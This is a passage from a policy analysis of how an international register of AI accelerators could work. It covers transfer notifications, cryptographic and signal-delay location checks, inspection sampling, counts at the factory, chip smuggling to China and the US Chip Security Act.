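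A fixed threshold would work better than a percentage, because what chips can do depends on how many there are, not on the size of the building they came from. The parties might require a message for any change of one rack or more or, to match the draft treaty, for any change above 16 H100-equivalents. The rule would also have to apply to departures and arrivals separately. If only the net change counted, as under the CFE Treaty, an owner could send away 50,000 chips, bring in 50,000 others and report nothing.

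Some exemptions would still make sense. Shavit suggests exempting individuals who buy data-center chips, as long as they hold a small share of the total, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting tracking to certain chips or quantities to protect privacy. A university laboratory with eight H100s could then replace a broken one without telling a foreign government.

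### Who would send the messages

Private companies own most accelerators, so the messages would probably travel in two stages. A company would report to an office of its own government, which would check the report and forward it to the other state. The US Air Force had a similar arrangement within the government, in which bases reported to its Central Node. In the United States, an obvious choice for the office that receives company reports is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

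*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to see where exported chips are, who acquires or uses them, and for what. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could do the checking, depending on the method. The paper suggests that such methods could also help monitor a future international agreement. An export system would supply only part of the register, though, because a treaty partner would also want to know about chips that never left the United States.

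Companies could produce the reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls them "sophisticated market players fully capable of tracking and reporting these transfers". They may be less willing, because a list of a company's chips and sites would reveal to competitors how fast it was expanding. START I's secrecy rules would partly address this, since they let governments publish totals while keeping coordinates secret. But those rules protected each state's secrets from the public, and a cloud company might worry more about the foreign government receiving its data.

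A few large companies could send many of the messages. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies ("hyperscale" customers, in Nvidia's terms) accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, or 56 percent. Growth rates given by Tom's Hardware imply a share of about 69 percent a year earlier. Smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses are buying more, so a register would have to cover a growing number of owners, some without staff who know the rules. Small states had similar trouble under the CFE Treaty.

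Both the seller and the buyer could report each delivery. If a server maker reported sending 720 chips and the cloud company reported receiving 648, the difference would be one 72-chip rack, and the government would know which two companies to ask. Requiring both reports would double the number of messages, but software could match most pairs without anyone reading them. The two reports would be less useful if the same company wrote both.

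The agreement would also need a rule for chips abroad. Suppose an American company owns a data center in a country that has not joined the agreement. Under the CFE Treaty, a tank's location decided whether it fell under the limits, so a similar agreement on chips could leave out this data center. A rule based on ownership would include it, but the American government would then have to report on a building where it has no police or inspectors. The safest rule would require a report if either the owner or the building came under a party's jurisdiction, and the parties would use the serial numbers to remove duplicates.

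The owner of an accelerator is often not its user. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave. An AI developer could go from 10,000 rented chips to 100,000 overnight without any chip moving or changing owner, so the change would trigger no notification. This gap would be acceptable in a treaty that limited how many accelerators each country had, but a treaty on training runs would also need cloud companies to report on their large customers.

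### The US–China channel

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to such a treaty, have taken a small step toward regular communication about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", Axios reported.

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell the other that something has gone wrong, or ask whether it has. If an AI system attacked computers in the other country, for example, an early message might keep officials there from mistaking the attack for a deliberate act by the state. In this respect the channel resembles the 2013 arrangement between Washington and Moscow on cyber incidents. It does not by itself give either side a list of the other's accelerators, or require either to report when 10,000 of them move. Neither government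 would have a reason to mention a large delivery of chips, because a delivery is not an incident.

The channel could still be useful later if the United States and China ever agreed on a chip register. They could begin with an existing office and staff who already knew each other, just as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were already working when they were needed for START I. The two countries would still have to negotiate the starting inventory, the message formats and the deadlines.

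## How a chip notification could be checked

If the United States told China that 720 accelerators had arrived at a data center, China would need a way to check the claim. The table shows why missile reports were easier to check than chip reports would be.

| What helped with missiles | Does it hold for accelerators? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Few factories | Mostly; only a few plants can make leading chips | None needed |
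| Size visible from space | Only for the buildings | Electronic checks and visits |
| Fixed permitted locations | No | A treaty list of permitted data centers |
| Identifiers that inspectors could read | Yes, but labels are easy to fake | Secret keys inside the chips |
| State ownership | No; companies own most of them | Company reports, backed by criminal law |

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts of power, so the building is easy to spot in satellite images. But an image does not show whether the building holds 100,000 chips or 60,000, and a site with 1,000 chips may look like an ordinary warehouse.

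A chip treaty could allow large numbers of accelerators only at listed sites. New START had a similar rule, under which a missile at an unlisted facility was a violation in itself. Satellites would rarely spot a breach, but a customs officer or an informer might, and finding one rack in an unlisted warehouse would be enough to establish a violation.

The lack of state ownership is harder to fix. If a Russian missile was at the wrong base, the Russian government had put it there, but a smuggler may have sold a missing chip without the government's knowledge. The parties would have to agree on how many missing chips a government could explain as crime and how quickly it had to investigate.

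### Telling one chip from another

Inspectors could read serial numbers in a data center, as they did at missile bases, but a serial number on a sticker can be copied onto fake equipment. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of equipment they had already shipped. An inspector who read only the stickers would have found nothing wrong, so Avellar and Grunewald, who describe the case, recommend also checking that the equipment works.

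A dummy server cannot pass a test that uses a cryptographic key. The maker stores a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. To check the chip, a verification server sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the verification server uses the public key to confirm the signature. An old reply cannot be recorded and reused because each check uses a different random number.

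Anyone who extracts the key can copy it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design the key's protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. An attacker might be able to read the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. The owner could then move the real chip elsewhere and leave a decoy at the declared site to answer the server. Each chip has its own key, though, so moving 1,000 chips this way would require extracting 1,000 keys.

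Unplugging a chip is much cheaper. An owner might also be able to install older firmware (the chip's built-in software) that lacks the location check. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is probably not secure enough. A treaty could require an inspection of any chip that had not responded to a location check for, say, a week.

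Tee and Happel want to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the processors within a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. This order differs slightly from chip to chip. The server chooses a number that changes the conditions of the race, so an owner cannot simply replay an old result.

Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 H200s in 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The result is promising, but the trial was very small. If the single-run error rate of 1.2 percent held for 10 million chips, each round of checks would misidentify 120,000 of them, and distinguishing 10 million chips is surely harder than distinguishing 24. They also have not shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after the chip is moved or in a hotter room.

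### What a signal's delay can prove

Once a server knows which chip is answering, it can use the time the answer takes to limit how far away the chip is. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fibre. For a round trip of one millisecond:

300,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 150 km

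200,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 100 km through fibre

| Round trip | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light. The chip may still be near if the reply is slow, since the network may be busy or the owner may have added a delay.

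Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore. China's southernmost province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply in two milliseconds would therefore rule out China. The test is weaker in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, because even a one-millisecond reply could still come from a chip just inside China.

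Several servers can narrow down the chip's position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how each "landmark" server, at a known location, converts its delay into an estimated distance, and software finds the point that best fits all the distances. These estimates usually rely on assumptions about network speed. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner with a private fibre link faster than assumed could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The owner could not exceed the speed of light, but a test based on that limit alone leaves a larger area to search.

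Signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, compared with at most five for a restricted area under START I. Signal delay can therefore usually show which country a chip is in, but it cannot confirm that 720 chips have arrived at one data center rather than another in the same city.

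Fingerprints would make the timing less reliable because each run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made it run one percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 kilometres if the signal travels through fibre. Tee and Happel recognise this problem. The program would need a much shorter or very predictable running time before it could replace keys in a location check.

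None of these methods works while a chip is in a box. Departure and arrival notifications would be most useful during shipping, because they would show who last held a chip that never came online.

### Tracking tools in use

Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks the location of its TPU chips across its data centers to guard against theft, according to two unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

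Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. TechInformed describes it as optional software that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They will use it to show the identity and location of their chips when audited by BIS, the American export control agency.

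Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly one percent of the about 10 million AI chips it had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalties either.

Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust a check that runs on Nvidia's servers, and Americans would feel the same about Huawei's. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements, so in a treaty each side would probably want its own servers or jointly run ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Even at the upper figure, a network checking 10 million chips would cost about $1.25 per chip a year.

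### How many chips to inspect

Electronic checks can cover every connected chip, but inspectors still have to visit some sites to look for decoys. They do not need to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction *p* of the chips on a site's list is missing, and inspectors choose *n* entries at random. The chance that every chip they look for is there is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, this has to be no more than 0.05:

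*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If one percent are missing, *n* is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Share missing | Chips to check | Missing from a site with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 10,000 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 100 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If each check takes two minutes, one inspector needs about ten hours to check 299 chips and 100 hours to check 2,995. A team of nine, the maximum under the CFE Treaty, could check 2,995 chips in about 11 hours.

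Sampling becomes difficult when even a small number of missing chips matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict any group of more than 16 H100s. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 16 chips had gone from a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 of them. A treaty that relied on sampling would probably have to accept that owners could hide small numbers of chips.

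Inspectors will also find innocent gaps. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would be 450 a year. If the owner takes 14 days to update the register after each replacement:

450 × 14 ÷ 365 = about 17 chips wrongly listed on an average day

An inspector who checks 2,995 chips has about a 40 percent chance of coming across one of these. If a single chip is missing, the inspector should therefore ask about recent repairs before accusing anyone.

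The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or have time to borrow replacements from another site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check chips without visiting the site. The inspecting agency picks serial numbers at random from a register, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. An owner who has sent a chip to another country will struggle to get it back in time. The embassy staff would have to recognise fakes, and the owner would be without the chip for a few days unless the agency lent a spare. For a treaty, the parties might prefer a neutral office, since neither would want to hand its best chips to the other.

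### Undeclared chips and the factory gate

Suppose a state has 11 million accelerators but declares only 10 million, all of which are where the register lists them. Inspectors could check every declared chip and find none missing, because the other million are not on the register. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had this problem in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald write that its reliance on inspections of particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later used much broader information about each state.

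An independent count of production would expose the missing million:

chips that should exist = chips that left the factories − chips destroyed under observation

The American monitors at Votkinsk provided a count of this kind for mobile missiles, but they could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. A worker could carry an accelerator out in a bag, so monitors at a chip plant would have to compare what goes in with what comes out. Their count would have to include faulty chips, which the plant would have to destroy in front of them.

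The best place to count is probably the plant that packages the finished chips. Suppose monitors instead counted silicon wafers, the discs on which a factory makes chips. If each wafer has room for 60 accelerators and between 60 and 80 percent of them work, 10,000 wafers yield:

10,000 × 60 × 0.6 = 360,000

10,000 × 60 × 0.8 = 480,000

The owner could hide up to 120,000 chips in that range. The share of chips that work is also a trade secret. After packaging and testing, each working chip can have a key and a serial number, and monitors can count chips directly.

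This would be more complicated than it was under START I, which put monitors at plants in the two parties' own territory. Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading American-designed accelerators, so an agreement between the United States and China would need monitors in Taiwan, whose status the two governments dispute, as well as at the plants in China that make Huawei's chips.

A secret factory would make the count unreliable, but a factory for advanced chips is hard to hide and needs specialised machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A treaty could track those machines too. Informers may be more useful than any technology for finding small numbers of undeclared chips. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report export violations, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner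 (2026).

### Chips sold before an agreement

A new count at the factory would miss the roughly 20 million accelerators that companies had shipped by late 2025, and the millions shipped since. Their makers know the first buyer, but many chips then pass through distributors and a large, scattered group of resellers. According to TechSpot, BIS had no information in May 2025 on where exported chips had ended up.

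Many older chips are also harder to check electronically. According to Nvidia's technical description, Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can cryptographically confirm the identity of only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. About three million of the ten million chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025 were Blackwells. Inspectors would need another method for the other seven million or so. Developers have built a prototype location check for the H100, so some of these chips may only need new software.

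The starting inventory would therefore depend on what owners declared. Governments could encourage honesty by promising not to punish owners for past smuggling, and makers could refuse repairs and software updates for unregistered chips. Inspectors could also record the chips' fingerprints on their first visit, though Tee and Happel would prefer to have them recorded before sale.

Some old chips would stay hidden, and they would lose importance only slowly. Epoch AI's highest estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The five largest designers shipped 3.9 million in the third quarter of that year alone, so the hidden share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly, but the hidden chips could still do as much work as before. Even the 290,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's lowest estimate, running together at half their peak speed, could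 reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about two hours.

### Smuggling to China

Epoch's highest figure is more than five times its lowest. A range this wide is unsurprising because smugglers who avoid being caught do not report their sales. Comparing the range with the criminal cases is one way to test it.

The largest is the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say the three men conspired to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At about $25,000 for an H100-class chip, that would buy:

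$2,500,000,000 ÷ $25,000 = 100,000 chips

The real number would be lower, because a server contains other expensive parts and newer chips cost more. Still, one alleged scheme could account for up to a third of Epoch's lowest estimate. An earlier set of smuggling operations involved more than $160 million of chips, according to Parameter, or about 6,400 chips at the same price. These cases make the lower end of Epoch's range believable, but they are little help in judging the upper end, because nobody knows what share of smugglers the police catch.

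American investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. The company is under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling to China but says it complies with export laws, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Nvidia has consistently played down chip smuggling to China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it, The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports. By October 2026 the company's position was that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount compared with China's existing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with estimates of the smuggling. Huawei had sold about 1.25 million AI chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 825,000 H100s at the conversion rate for its recent models. Epoch's lowest estimate of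 smuggled computing capacity is about a third of that total, and its highest is nearly double.

A register with random return requests would detect smuggling on this scale fairly easily. If 290,000 of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were in China illegally, they would make up 1.4 percent of the stock. About 210 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one smuggled chip, provided that every chip was in the register and the chips were of similar power.

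### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make American exporters track where their chips go. His version gave companies 180 days to add location checks to advanced chips for export, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Later House drafts allowed a year and gave the Commerce Department more discretion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists possible methods, including on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and signals to landmark servers.

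The bill would also require exporters to notify the Commerce Department if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A treaty register would need routine reports of lawful moves as well, because without them nobody could tell whether a chip was in the wrong place.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Senate then included it and two related measures in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs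 on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure removed from the defence bill. This time the administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

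Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text asks for "periodic" rather than random audits, so an owner could move chips in time for a visit. She says she has no legal experience, but the point is sound. The text does not prevent the Commerce Department from making the audits random, and the sampling calculation above works only if they are random.

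The other two measures deal mainly with sales. The AI Overwatch Act would block exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

The Commerce Department has also begun to regulate the remote use of chips. New rules took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to data centers that serve customers in countries barred from buying them. A location check would not reveal a breach of these rules, because the chips can stay in Malaysia while a company in China uses them.

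### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, complains that the industry wants proof from worldwide use before it will accept any use. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has since made the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, although the decision has not shown that the tool can withstand an owner who wants to cheat.

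Some owners fear that a tracking feature would let hackers in or give the American government a hidden off switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the bill prohibited features that weakened cybersecurity or disabled a chip without due process. Nvidia describes its monitoring program as read-only and has published the code so that customers can inspect it. These safeguards are reasonable, but Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have reason to suspect that tracking is a first step towards control.

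Trade secrets are easier to protect. Fleet Intelligence collects data on temperature, power and use, and a rival might work out from it when a company was training a large model. But a location check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its reply. A treaty could bar the program from sending anything else, and owners could confirm from the published code that it didn't.

Governments also worry that a list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets. For large commercial sites, the list adds little to what satellites show, and a location estimate accurate only to 20 miles is too imprecise for aiming a missile. The objection is stronger for secret military sites. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could measure its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself, then prove only that it was in a permitted area. That would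 suit a military user better, but it depends on secure hardware that today's chips do not have.

The servers are cheap, but companies would need expensive staff time to maintain records, host inspectors and investigate chips that stopped responding. This cost would burden smaller cloud companies most.

Critics also say that foreign customers might turn to untracked chips from other countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The CAIS Action Fund replies that reliable tracking would let BIS approve more exports, which would help American companies. Both effects are plausible under an American law that applies only to American technology. A treaty that also covered Huawei would leave buyers with far fewer untracked alternatives. But China's government already opposes location checks on the chips China buys from the United States,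 and such a treaty would require it to accept them on Chinese chips too.
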